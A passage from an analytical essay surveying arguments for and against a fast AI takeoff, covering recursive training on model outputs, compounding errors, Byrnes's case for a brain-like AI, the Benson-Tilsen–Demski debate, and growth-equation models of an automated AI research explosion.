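Even if a model can learn human behaviour from data, a fast takeoff would have to go well beyond it, and there is no stock of superhuman writing to learn from. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue that one possible substitute, having each model write the training data for the next, is not self-improvement.

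Let Q stand for the probabilities that the old model gives to every possible text, and R for those of its successor. If the successor trains only to predict the old model's output, its average error is

loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how unpredictable the old model's output is, and the successor can't change it. D(Q‖R) measures how much the successor's probabilities differ from the old model's. It is zero only when they are the same, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of the old model.

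In practice the successor will be worse than a copy, because the old model can write only a finite number of samples. Suppose the old model gives an idea a probability of 0.01 and writes 100 samples. The chance that the idea appears in none of them is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. In that case, a successor that matches the frequencies in the samples will give the idea a probability of zero, so neither it nor any later model that learns only from its output will ever write the idea. The idea can also survive the first round and disappear in the second, which raises the chance of losing it within two rounds to about 0.53.

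Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as the probability that two random samples differ, and calculate that each round removes an average of 1/N of it, where N is the number of samples per round. With 100 samples a round, about 37% of the diversity is left after 100 rounds.

Real training is less extreme because a neural network doesn't simply copy frequencies, and may still give some probability to things it hasn't seen. Developers can also keep the old data, and it takes little outside data to prevent the loss. For example, outside data might make up half of the first update, a third of the second, a quarter of the third, and so on. By the ninety-ninth update their share is only 1%, but with unlimited samples they have removed 99% of the original error. If their share instead shrinks as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original error remains forever. The result depends on the total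 correction over time, so the share can fall towards zero as long as it doesn't fall too quickly.

An outside check changes the result much more. Suppose a model finds a valid proof of some theorem in 1% of its attempts, and makes 1,000 attempts. A proof checker, a program that tests whether each step follows from the last, will accept about 10 of them. If the successor trains only on those 10 and matches them perfectly, it will prove the theorem every time. Copying tends to eliminate rare outcomes, but here the checker has filtered out everything except the rare outcome, so copying makes it the normal one. The method is useful only if what the model learns also helps it prove other theorems.

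The proof checker contributes at most one bit per attempt, valid or invalid, but that bit doesn't depend on the model's existing estimates. It adds no new facts about the world, because the axioms already determine which proofs are valid. It makes implicit information usable, much as factoring a large number reveals factors the number already had. An experiment goes further, because it may produce information that no amount of computation could have extracted from the training data.

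The argument about lost information therefore applies only when the loop is closed, with the same model supplying the examples, the target and the judgement. Zenil and colleagues agree, noting that a chess program can generate all its own games and still improve because the rules decide who wins. They also think that some of the newest systems from frontier developers, including Fable and Astra, are no longer purely statistical language models and are better candidates for this kind of discovery, though still limited. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards has an outside check by definition, so the theorem about copying doesn't apply to it.

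Their remaining worry, which is a good one, is that an intelligence explosion would have to improve AI in areas where nobody has written a test, so the system would eventually have to improve its own tests too. If the same model proposes and evaluates a change, a rising score may only mean that its proposals increasingly match its own evaluations. This is close to Meadows's objection that AI does worst when nobody can say in advance what a correct answer looks like, but it doesn't show that AI can't learn to design good experiments.

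### Errors that accumulate

LeCun argues that a language model's errors compound as its answer gets longer. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose that every token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and that the model can never recover. Then the chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1% and 1,000 tokens, this is about 0.00004. Better training only postpones the problem to longer answers. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the chance at 1,000 tokens to 37%, but at 10,000 tokens it is about 0.00005.

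The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and permanent. If the model instead makes no errors on nine tasks in ten and gets 10% of the tokens wrong on the tenth, its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 90% of the tasks.

Correcting errors makes an even bigger difference. If the model corrects 90% of its errors, an error rate of 1% per step becomes an effective rate of 0.1%, and it completes 37% of 1,000-step tasks. If it corrects 99%, it completes about 90% of them. People routinely rely on correction too. A typist who hits the wrong key once in every hundred strokes can still hand in a clean page by fixing the mistakes along the way.

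METR's measurements show that agents already succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person many hours. If such a task takes 100,000 tokens, the rate of fatal errors can't be much above 7 per million tokens. So either the models make very few serious errors or they recover from most of them. Recovery is easier for an agent that writes software, because it can run the program, read the error message and try again.

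LeCun's own proposal, a system that plans with a world model, has the same problem. It has to predict the result of one action, then use that prediction to predict the result of the next, so small mistakes will also accumulate. The natural solution is to act, look at what happened and plan again, but a language model with tools can do that too.

The argument is stronger where a model has no outside feedback to check its answers against. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews attempts to have models improve their own answers, and reports that the gains usually stop after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Much of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before most of the recent work on reinforcement learning. Because only the final answer counts in that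 training, it can reward a model for noticing a mistake halfway through a problem. The older evidence is still a reason to doubt that a model can correct itself as reliably in philosophy as in programming.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a deeper limit, based on an idea from the mathematician John von Neumann. He thought that machines could build only machines simpler than themselves unless they exceeded some threshold of complexity, above which they could build more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues propose that language models face a similar threshold, which a model would cross only if it had an adequate description of its own workings and could use it to choose modifications. They offer this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't establish that current models fall below the threshold. Their condition also seems stricter than an intelligence explosion would require.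 Human researchers improve language models every year without understanding most of what goes on inside them, and an AI could presumably do the same.

### What a network can express and what training can find

These arguments are about whether training would find a program for general cognition, and none of them shows that a neural network can't express one. Van Rooij's team assumes that a suitable program exists, and Zenil's team accepts that a network could in principle learn almost any procedure. The approximation theorem that Chugg criticised doesn't show that training would find such a program.

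Experiments provide good evidence that training can miss a solution that a network could express. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) collects several examples involving transformers, the type of network behind language models. Researchers trained transformers on addition or multiplication and then tested them on longer numbers. The researchers made major advances but never got perfect results, even after simplifying the task. In related work, transformers learned shortcuts that gave nearly perfect answers on problems like those in training and failed on others. A shortcut and the real method can produce the same answers on every training example, so the training score gives no reason to prefer the real method. These experiments used specially trained networks in 2023 and 2024, and they don't show how well a current model with a calculator can multiply.

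Zenil and colleagues tested a more general claim, held by some researchers, that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. This is an idealised way to make predictions that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. The team asked 26 models to predict the next digit in sequences generated by small programs, and compared them with a simple code that estimates probabilities from how often each symbol has appeared. A predictor that mixed many hypotheses and gave this code a tenth of the weight could never trail it by more than 3.32 bits. After 24 symbols, the best model trailed by 4.5 bits and the median model by 36.5, which means the median model gave a sequence roughly a hundred billion times less probability than the simple code did. The largest model had 35 billion parameters, and the test used the models' immediate predictions,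 so it provides little evidence about what a frontier model could work out with time and tools.

*The subset parity learning problem* gives the clearest example of a task that a neural network can do but can't learn by training in any reasonable time. A lamp is connected to a row of 100 switches. Somebody has secretly chosen a subset of the switches, and the lamp is on when an odd number of those are up. A small network with the right weights can predict the lamp perfectly, but gradient-based training, which improves the weights in small steps, can't find those weights in a reasonable time. A guess that includes one wrong switch is right only half the time, no better than a guess that is wrong about all of them. The error therefore doesn't fall as training gets closer to the right subset, and there are about 10^30 subsets to try.

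Yet a computer can easily solve the puzzle with a version of the elimination method taught in algebra. Each setting of the switches gives one equation about the secret subset, and somewhat more than 100 observations are enough to solve the equations. Gradient descent on examples of the lamp would never teach a language model the subset, but a model trained on text about elimination can write the program and run it.

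## The case that a new kind of AI is needed and would take off fast

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would work like a brain, accepts most of what sceptics say about language models but still expects a fast takeoff. He explains why in *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 post with a note added in July 2026. He thinks language models will never become superintelligent, by which he means able to figure things out much better and faster than people in essentially every domain. He thinks a different kind of AI will, within about two years of first doing anything impressive.

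Byrnes's example of what AI lacks is the ability to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, all without human help. If people were like current AI, he says, they could do small parts of this job, but angels would have to keep stepping in to hand out tasks and hold the project together. He expects language models to keep needing this kind of help even with images, tools and reinforcement learning. He states this as a belief and doesn't defend it in the post, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks AI needs a little less help each year.

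### The cortex as proof

Byrnes does defend the claim that a much better learning algorithm exists and nobody has found it. His evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the human brain. He thinks the cortex is more or less a single learning algorithm, which starts from random settings and runs on about 100 million similar units. Anyone who doubts this can make the same argument about the whole brain. The brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the savannah.

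Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. If one of them were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a program that learned languages and ran companies. Existing simulations are far less capable. Byrnes concludes that there is at least one algorithm for general cognition that nobody has yet discovered.

The brain proves that general cognition is possible without an internet's worth of text, but it is much weaker evidence that language models work on the wrong principle. One reader of the post pointed out that we might fail to recognise a familiar algorithm inside the cortex, and quoted the researcher Beren Millidge as saying that machine learning has already discovered many of the cortex's secrets. Another reader, who had modelled the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain that help to select actions), thought that the cortex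 and language models both build a large predictive model of the world. On that view, what language models lack is elsewhere in the brain, and AGI might be a language model with some extra parts. In reply to a similar suggestion, Byrnes said that developers already know about the other parts and use them where they help. Nobody can settle the disagreement without understanding the cortex.

### The ceiling on imitation

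If language models lack the core of intelligence, something else must explain why they are so useful. Byrnes thinks it is imitation. Pretraining makes a model more likely to write whatever people wrote in the same context. People don't learn like this. If Bob says something that Alice doesn't understand, she'll say "huh?" rather than start repeating it in similar situations.

Imitation quickly gives a model a great deal of ability, but Byrnes thinks it can take the model only roughly as far as what people already know. A learner that doesn't depend on imitation doesn't have that limit. For example, children who grow up without a grammatical language will invent one together, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a sign language, but a language model that had never seen a grammatical sentence would not.

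A natural objection is that developers no longer rely on imitation alone, since reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, whether or not a person ever wrote it. Byrnes answered this in July 2026, in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*. Pretraining gives the model feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning may give it a single pass or fail for a very long attempt. He estimates that even if reinforcement learning took half of the training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. He also points out that models still reason in fairly readable English before they answer. Reinforcement learning does little to keep that reasoning readable, so he would expect it to be much closer to gibberish if reinforcement learning had remade the models.

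But some information matters more than the rest. One reader of the 2026 post compared knowing which pastry a particular bakery is famous for with knowing how to reason, which might take up very little space and still be crucial. Byrnes broadly agreed, and changed a heading about reinforcement learning from the claim that it contributes little to capabilities to the claim that it conveys little information.

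In the comments, Byrnes gives the example of a problem that takes 20 steps, where a pretrained model gets each step right 10% of the time. The model will solve the problem about once in 10^20 attempts, which is effectively never. If reinforcement learning raises the rate to 95% per step, the model will succeed 36% of the time. Byrnes argues that this isn't really a new way to solve the problem, because the model could already take each step. That's true, but anyone who needed the problem solved would call it a new ability. Imitation may limit which ideas a model starts with, but it limits what the model can achieve by combining them much less.

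By the time of these comments, language models had produced new mathematics, including a result on the unit distance conjecture. Byrnes thinks mathematicians can absorb such results quickly using concepts they already have, more like learning a stranger's name than spending years on a textbook. He contrasts this with AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of human play at chess and Go in 72-hour training runs. He says reinforcement learning has done nothing on that scale for language models. The comparison seems right, but it sets a very high bar. Hardly any human researchers have rebuilt a field from nothing either, and AI companies still find human researchers worth hiring.

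### From human level to far beyond it

AlphaZero is also Byrnes's model for the takeoff. Building a program that could teach itself to play as well as a skilled person took a lot of work, but making it far better than any person then took very little. He expects the same of an AI that learns about the world from scratch. For a long time it will be worse than a language model at nearly everything, and few people will care about it. It will become impressive only once it has learned language and can do intellectual work that language models can't. He thinks that by then it will already have overcome any obstacle that could have kept it from reaching superintelligence.

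The system could also go well beyond human level. Developers could give it more neurons, run it faster, make it care more about ideas than about gossip, and let many copies share what they learn.

Byrnes guesses that it might take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first clearly relevant system to superintelligence. At the top of that range, 15 people could do it in two years. In *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to a takeoff, the same gap takes millions of person-years. Byrnes's guess in calendar time is 0 to 2 years, where zero would mean that a single training run passed both points, perhaps in the same week. He also guesses that one consumer gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch, with about a thousandth of the computation used for the language models of 2022. He says he won't defend this last figure in the post.

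If Byrnes is right, a fast takeoff doesn't need an intelligence explosion. In the terms of Bostrom's formula, people who expect language models to take off usually think improvement will be hard but AI will put enormous effort into it. Byrnes thinks improvement will be easy enough for a small human team to manage. In his view, an AI that excelled at AI research would do so because of an ability that extended to everything else, and by then the transition that matters would already have happened. This is a stronger version of the sceptics' first premise than most sceptics hold, because it makes general cognition the cause of the takeoff.

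The same ability would let the AI take up new kinds of work without a development project for each one. A person can get much better at operating an unfamiliar robot by remote control in a few hours, without being redesigned. In a reply, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that this would change the speed of takeoff much, since an AI could also design its own training for a new job. Byrnes answered that such training is often slow or expensive, and sometimes impossible. Training a language model to run a restaurant, for instance, might require a huge collection of restaurant owners' emails and files.

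Greenblatt also thinks the AlphaZero comparison supports a slower climb. There is some evidence for Byrnes in one training run, where a version of the related program AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat better than the best in 25 hours. But Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range, and some of the good ones learned from human games.

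Greenblatt estimates that AlphaZero gained 2 to 4 standard deviations of human playing ability for every tenfold increase in computation. Improving from a skilled player (2 standard deviations above the median) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5 above) would therefore take perhaps 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI that has caught up with top humans more generally, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation.

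Whether that is a lot depends on how much computing power the first human-level AI needs. If it needed only one gaming card, an AI company could find 40,000 times as much computing power without building anything. If it already filled a data centre, the company would have to wait for new hardware or better algorithms. So the one-card guess, which Byrnes declines to defend, is an important part of the argument for a fast takeoff.

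### What could spread the progress out

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher known for arguing that takeoff will be gradual, made the standard objection to a sudden jump. He argues that developers will use speed, scale and large numbers of copies before AI reaches human level, to make up for whatever it does badly, so few easy improvements will be left when it gets there.

Byrnes replies that this may be true of any one ingredient but can't be true of all of them. For progress to be gradual, some problem would have to let the AI do impressive things yet keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one that would. If researchers did get stuck, he thinks a broad understanding of the brain would let them make sense of 100,000 neuroscience papers and copy the remaining tricks. In his 2026 note, he adds that language models have had a long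 run of algorithmic improvements mostly because they depend on data and computing power, a dependence that a brain-like AI wouldn't share.

Greenblatt suggests that improving efficiency could be the slow part. An early version might need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts, and reducing that could take a long time. He expects someone to use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

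Another reader suggested that the brain might depend on, say, 20 separate innovations. Evolution keeps a change only if it helps fairly soon, so each innovation should be useful without the later ones. With a few of them, researchers might have an AGI that was extremely expensive, or about as capable as an unskilled worker. A third reader disagreed, comparing the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Similarly, people who copy the brain could have nothing that works until they finish, even though it evolved through stages that did work.

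Byrnes accepts that worse versions of the new kind of AI will come first, but he claims they will also be worse than language models, so they won't count as impressive. Greenblatt suggests that developers could get useful results sooner by mixing the new method with imitation. Byrnes suspects that imitation would hold the new method back, and that the mixture would be no better than a language model.

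This makes his prediction more likely to come true, but also less dramatic. A starting point of "better than language models" rises every time language models improve, so the step from there to superintelligence might be short partly because language models had already covered much of the distance. Byrnes compares language models to the older Go programs and the new kind of AI to AlphaGo. As Greenblatt points out, that comparison implies that language models will do a substantial share of human work before anything replaces them. That world would be very different from the one Byrnes expects, which is not wildly different from today's.

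Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance to the extreme scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 high-end AI chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He thinks takeoff will probably last between six months and a few years, which is still fast for a government trying to respond.

### Why nobody has found it yet

AI companies would pay a great deal for such an algorithm, so it is odd that nobody has it. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive suddenly when they could have arrived years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. But nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on improving suitcases, so these examples show only that people can overlook a simple idea.

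Byrnes's better example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Nobody has claimed the million-dollar prize for a proof, but a proof might still turn out to be short and elegant. This is a fair answer to the objection, but it is awkward for Byrnes because the conjecture dates from 1859. If a simple idea can elude people who badly want it for that long, we can't be very confident that the one needed for a new kind of AI will be found by 2050.

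He expects it in "probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025, though he admits that nobody knows. He notes that going from the first large language models in 2018 to GPT-4 took only five years, and that deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. He doubts that researchers will manage it in under five years given the current state of their work, and he thinks 2050 is too soon to rule out a longer wait.

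Byrnes simply denies that language models will become superintelligent first. He expects them to help find the new algorithm only in the way that Google and programming libraries help, and adds that even if they discovered it themselves, he would still be worried about what happened next. That's reasonable for someone whose subject is the danger of the new AI. But it doesn't reassure a sceptic about timing, because an algorithm that language models helped to find could arrive well before his range begins.

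One reader thought that if language models failed, there would be little reason to expect a better paradigm soon. A writer replied that researchers can now, for the first time, afford many experiments using as much computation as a human lifetime, which the writer put at very roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. That much computation cost around $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. The writer gave AGI about a 20% chance within a decade if current progress fizzled out. The reader asked why one lifetime should be the right amount, when evolution had used far more, but their views ended up fairly close.

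Byrnes can't make much use of this argument. A thousandth of GPT-4's training computation is about 2 × 10^22 operations, roughly 15 times less than the lifetime figure. If that's enough, computing power stopped being the obstacle a while ago. The new kind of AI then depends on somebody thinking of the idea, and cheaper computing won't bring that much closer.

### How many ideas are missing

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who also writes about AI risk, argues in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that AGI probably needs several more ideas comparable to probability distributions or gradient descent. He thinks such ideas depend on exceptional thinkers and that many of the ideas have to come in sequence, so hiring more people helps only a little. He gives AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving in the 10 to 15 years after he wrote, with a median date of around 2075, but says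 he has almost no idea how much understanding is missing.

He is particularly unimpressed by claims that AI needs only one more thing, such as memory or self-play. A working example of an idea may have very little of the power people imagine when they name it. AlphaZero learns by self-play, and evolution arguably does too, but evolution's version is far richer than a program playing a board game against a copy of itself. The same caution applies to Byrnes's use of AlphaZero and to treating agents' notes as a solution to continual learning.

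In 2025 Benson-Tilsen debated Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Demski began by putting the probability of superintelligence by about 2030 at 50% to 60%. He first argued that models had gone from writing like a schoolchild to writing like a graduate student in six years, and that it would be an odd coincidence if they stopped at human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would not be a coincidence, because the models were learning from human writing. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument.

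His second argument was that developers keep raising the limit on what models can do. A model that only imitates people is limited to what they can demonstrate. One that learns from human ratings can, at best, do what people can recognise as good. With reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, the limit becomes whatever a computer can test, which may be far above human ability. Demski counted two such changes in about four years and saw no reason for them to stop. Models would still have faults, but researchers could fix them one at a time, since they can usually just try again when an experiment in AI capabilities fails.

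Benson-Tilsen accepted that AI would do more and more tasks, but he disputed that this was progress towards what he calls originariness, the ability to come up with an idea for oneself, even if somebody else had it first. He thinks children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to it, while language models copy the concept from people. Demski thought that models already had a little of this ability and would improve. He also worried that "creativity" would come to mean whatever AI couldn't yet do.

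Demski compared AI progress to water rising behind a dam of uncertain height. Benson-Tilsen said the water was rising because somebody had opened another dam upstream, the stock of human writing, and that this second dam was now fully open. He also compared the forecast to watching carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and predicting that horses would soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become that powerful, or nearly, but people had to invent engines first.

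They eventually agreed that the crux was probably whether the important parts of thinking are within reach of near-term models and their training data. Benson-Tilsen thought they were not. Mathematicians publish proofs but leave out the false starts, the half-ideas and the hunches about what to drop, so models train on the results of discovery without the process. This is a good argument against learning to discover things by imitation, but a weaker one against reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own false starts and is rewarded for recovering from them. But if Byrnes is right that reinforcement learning mostly adjusts what a model has learned by imitation, Benson-Tilsen may still be right about the deeper part of the process.

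Both of them also assumed that models did badly on really novel mathematics. Demski reported that when he asked for a proof of a new theorem, he usually got one that assumed what it was supposed to prove. The results Byrnes discussed a year later make this evidence out of date. But they don't settle the question of originariness, because Benson-Tilsen predicted that models wouldn't come up with many concepts that mathematicians found interesting, and a model can prove a theorem without coming up with any such concepts.

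By the end, Demski had lowered his estimate to about 30%. He had realised that his forecast depended on either one or two more big changes in training being enough, or scaling alone working before the money ran short around 2028. Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the AI companies' existing work would lead to AGI by 2030 at under 4%, and still wanted to know what justified 30%.

Demski answered that AI research has always had more ideas than it could try. A professor might have a plan for a thinking machine that would take several generations of graduate students 30 years to build. If AI could write the code in a few weeks, researchers could test that plan and every other neglected one, and combine whatever worked. Benson-Tilsen thinks the crucial ideas would still be missing, because they take long struggle and free time doesn't reliably produce them. Neither of them knows how many of those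 ideas are already in old papers that nobody had the staff to test.

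## The case that automating AI research is enough

Demski hopes that AI could test every neglected plan for a thinking machine. To do that, the AI would only have to do research quickly and cheaply, without needing deep ideas of its own. Some people who expect a fast takeoff go further and think a system that can do an AI researcher's job would be enough to start one, whether or not anybody would call what it does thinking. On this view, most disputes about explanations, agency and brains matter only if they bear on whether AI can do that job.

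Chan and colleagues make this case, arguing that an intelligence explosion is possible and deserves urgent preparation. They admit that the evidence is preliminary and partly mixed. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The research feedback loop

As AI systems get better at research, they add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better systems. Chan and colleagues focus on improvements in software, meaning algorithms, data, code and how labs organise research. A company can use a better system for research almost as soon as it exists, whereas better chips usually have to wait years for new factories. Chan and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research before most other work, because researchers do it on computers, many of the results are easy to measure, and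 AI companies know the work well and have a lot to gain from automating it.

Automating AI research could create a very large workforce. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate around 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If 500,000 tokens is equivalent to a researcher's day of work, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ.

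This estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems, and that OpenAI would stop serving customers. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact number. If an expert-level system needed 1,000 times as many tokens, OpenAI could still run 20,000 of them, enough to staff a large research department.

After full automation, the workforce would grow as software became more efficient. Chan and colleagues think even the current pace of efficiency improvements would multiply the workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

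### From research labour to a growth equation

More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because ideas may get harder to find. Ord starts from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, which allows for this:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the quality of the software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating work or waiting for each other. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers improve the software only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A takes a fixed group of researchers twice as long as the one before.

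With a fixed number of people, then, percentage growth keeps falling. AI changes this because better software provides more researchers. If C is the amount of computing power and A is the software's efficiency, then

L = C × A

since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the stock of chips barely changes while this happens, δ C^λ is roughly a constant, k, and the equation becomes

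dA/dt = k A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

Ord calls this exponent r, but Chan and colleagues use r for something else, so p is less confusing. When p is 1, growth is exponential. When p is above 1, which happens if λ is greater than β, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas, and A goes to infinity in a finite time. That time is the sum of the times needed for each small gain from the starting level to infinity. If the starting level and k are both 1, it equals 1/(p − 1), so A becomes infinite at time 2 when p is 1.5 and at time 5 when p is 1.2.

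| Time | Level if p = 1 | Level if p = 1.2 | Level if p = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 6.7 | 11 | 400 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 13 | infinite |
| 4 | 55 | 3,125 | |
| 4.9 | 134 | about 310 million | |
| 5 | 148 | infinite | |

One unit of time here is how long the software would take to double if it kept improving at its starting speed. At time 1, the path that reaches infinity at time 5 is only slightly ahead of ordinary exponential growth, so rough early measurements would hardly distinguish the two. Ord points out more generally that growth over any limited period can't prove or rule out an explosion unless we already know the form of the equation.

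Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects AI to reach infinity. A real process would run into some limit first, and the equation would stop describing it, so the question is how far A rises before then.

### What the equation assumes

The step from human researchers to L = C × A, in which AI does all of the research, assumes that AI can do it as well as people, which sceptics dispute. Chan and colleagues' own calculation makes the same assumption. The model shows what would follow if AI had this ability, but not that anyone can build such a system. Someone who agrees with Deutsch or Byrnes about language models could accept the algebra and still think that current methods will not produce the result it describes.

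Ord says the model describes a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, because the number of AI researchers grows while their intelligence stays the same. He thinks it may be a lower bound on what would happen, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But the lower bound is useful only if the researchers are good enough to begin with. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), a post for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

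Chan and colleagues accept that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. They mention this as a reason to expect faster growth, because making AI more capable would then be worth more than their equation allows. It also matters for Benson-Tilsen's view that AGI needs ideas from exceptional thinkers, because it is a reason to doubt that millions of copies of a system with no original ideas could start the feedback loop.

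Even unlimited efficiency might not produce general cognition. Ord points out that a system with unlimited computing power might still stop improving at tasks whose answers have no clear way to be scored. The loop could therefore end with AI still worse than people at some things. If general cognition has to appear during the loop, the people or AI systems doing the research still have to discover how to produce it.

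Chan and colleagues expect AI to become good enough at research because of trends, and the equations add no support for that expectation. They cite companies' reports that AI already does a growing share of the work, and an extrapolation in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028.

Full automation is also a demanding condition, because a few tasks that only people can do might hold up everything else. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Tom Davidson and others in which an explosion can still happen if automation of both software and hardware research advances quickly enough. But Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

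### Returns to research effort

Even if AI could automate AI research, diminishing returns might stop the explosion. Economists have found that fields from farming to drug development need more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. Chan and colleagues use r, the returns to research effort, to measure whether growth in research labour would outpace this growing need. Doubling research effort eventually doubles software quality if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2.

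In the symbols above, r = λ/β. This is a different quantity from Ord's exponent, although both pass 1 at the same point, when λ equals β. The relation between them is

p = 1 + β(r − 1)

For instance, if λ is 1.4 and β is 1, both r and p are 1.4. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.4, but p is only 1.2. In Ord's equation, with the starting values used above, the time to infinity would be 2.5 in the first case and 5 in the second. We can therefore work out from r alone whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly.

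Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. These figures suggest acceleration, but the uncertainty is large. For language models, the range they consider 90% likely is about 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. The ranges for the other two fields extend well below 1, in one case to 0.38.

Chan and colleagues use these results to work out how soon progress might become ten times faster:

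1. They average the central estimates for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39.
2. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so every doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.
3. They assume that the doubling just after full automation takes 4.5 months, based on how fast software has recently been improving. The next ones take 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on.
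4. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings. They add up nine, to be safe, and get about 17 months.

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This requires software to improve several hundredfold without reaching a limit, r to stay the same, and no other bottleneck to appear.

The estimate of λ, 1.40, is suspect. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, as though they never got in each other's way. Jones's theory doesn't allow λ to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, and hope that the ratio λ/β is more reliable than λ or β alone. But the 17-month figure depends on the individual values. If λ were 1 and the ratio stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. That's still fast, so this flaw alone isn't enough to support the sceptic's case.

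The data are a bigger problem. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers, but fields borrow from each other. Language models use residual connections, for example, which owe a lot to work in computer vision, and a count of papers about language leaves out that work. They had only an average growth rate for software quality, so they had to assume steady progress.

Another estimate of r uses figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language model training roughly tripled each year. If computing power counts for two thirds of the research input and labour for one third, the combined input grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than the software improved. That puts r at about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. The true value may be higher,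 because the estimate leaves out outside researchers, whose ideas OpenAI uses and whose numbers have probably grown more slowly.

Forethought's earlier report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. But its two writers are among Chan's co-authors, so it is not independent support. The estimates give a real reason to take an explosion seriously, though the view that r is slightly below 1 is also defensible.

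Economists have also tested these models mainly on economies where research effort grows by a few percent a year, and an explosion would involve growth many times faster. The simple model predicts that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress immediately, but in reality even brilliant ones couldn't do much in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

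### Compute limits

The 17-month calculation ignores the chips that experiments need. If AI supplies plenty of researchers but the stock of chips stays the same, each researcher has less computing power. Ho and Whitfill consider a standard formula in which a shortage of compute slows research but never stops it. In that formula, the returns to adding labour alone are r multiplied by labour's share of the research input. If that share is a third, estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to about 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low for the explosion to sustain itself. By my arithmetic, the same data support either conclusion, depending on how much compute matters.

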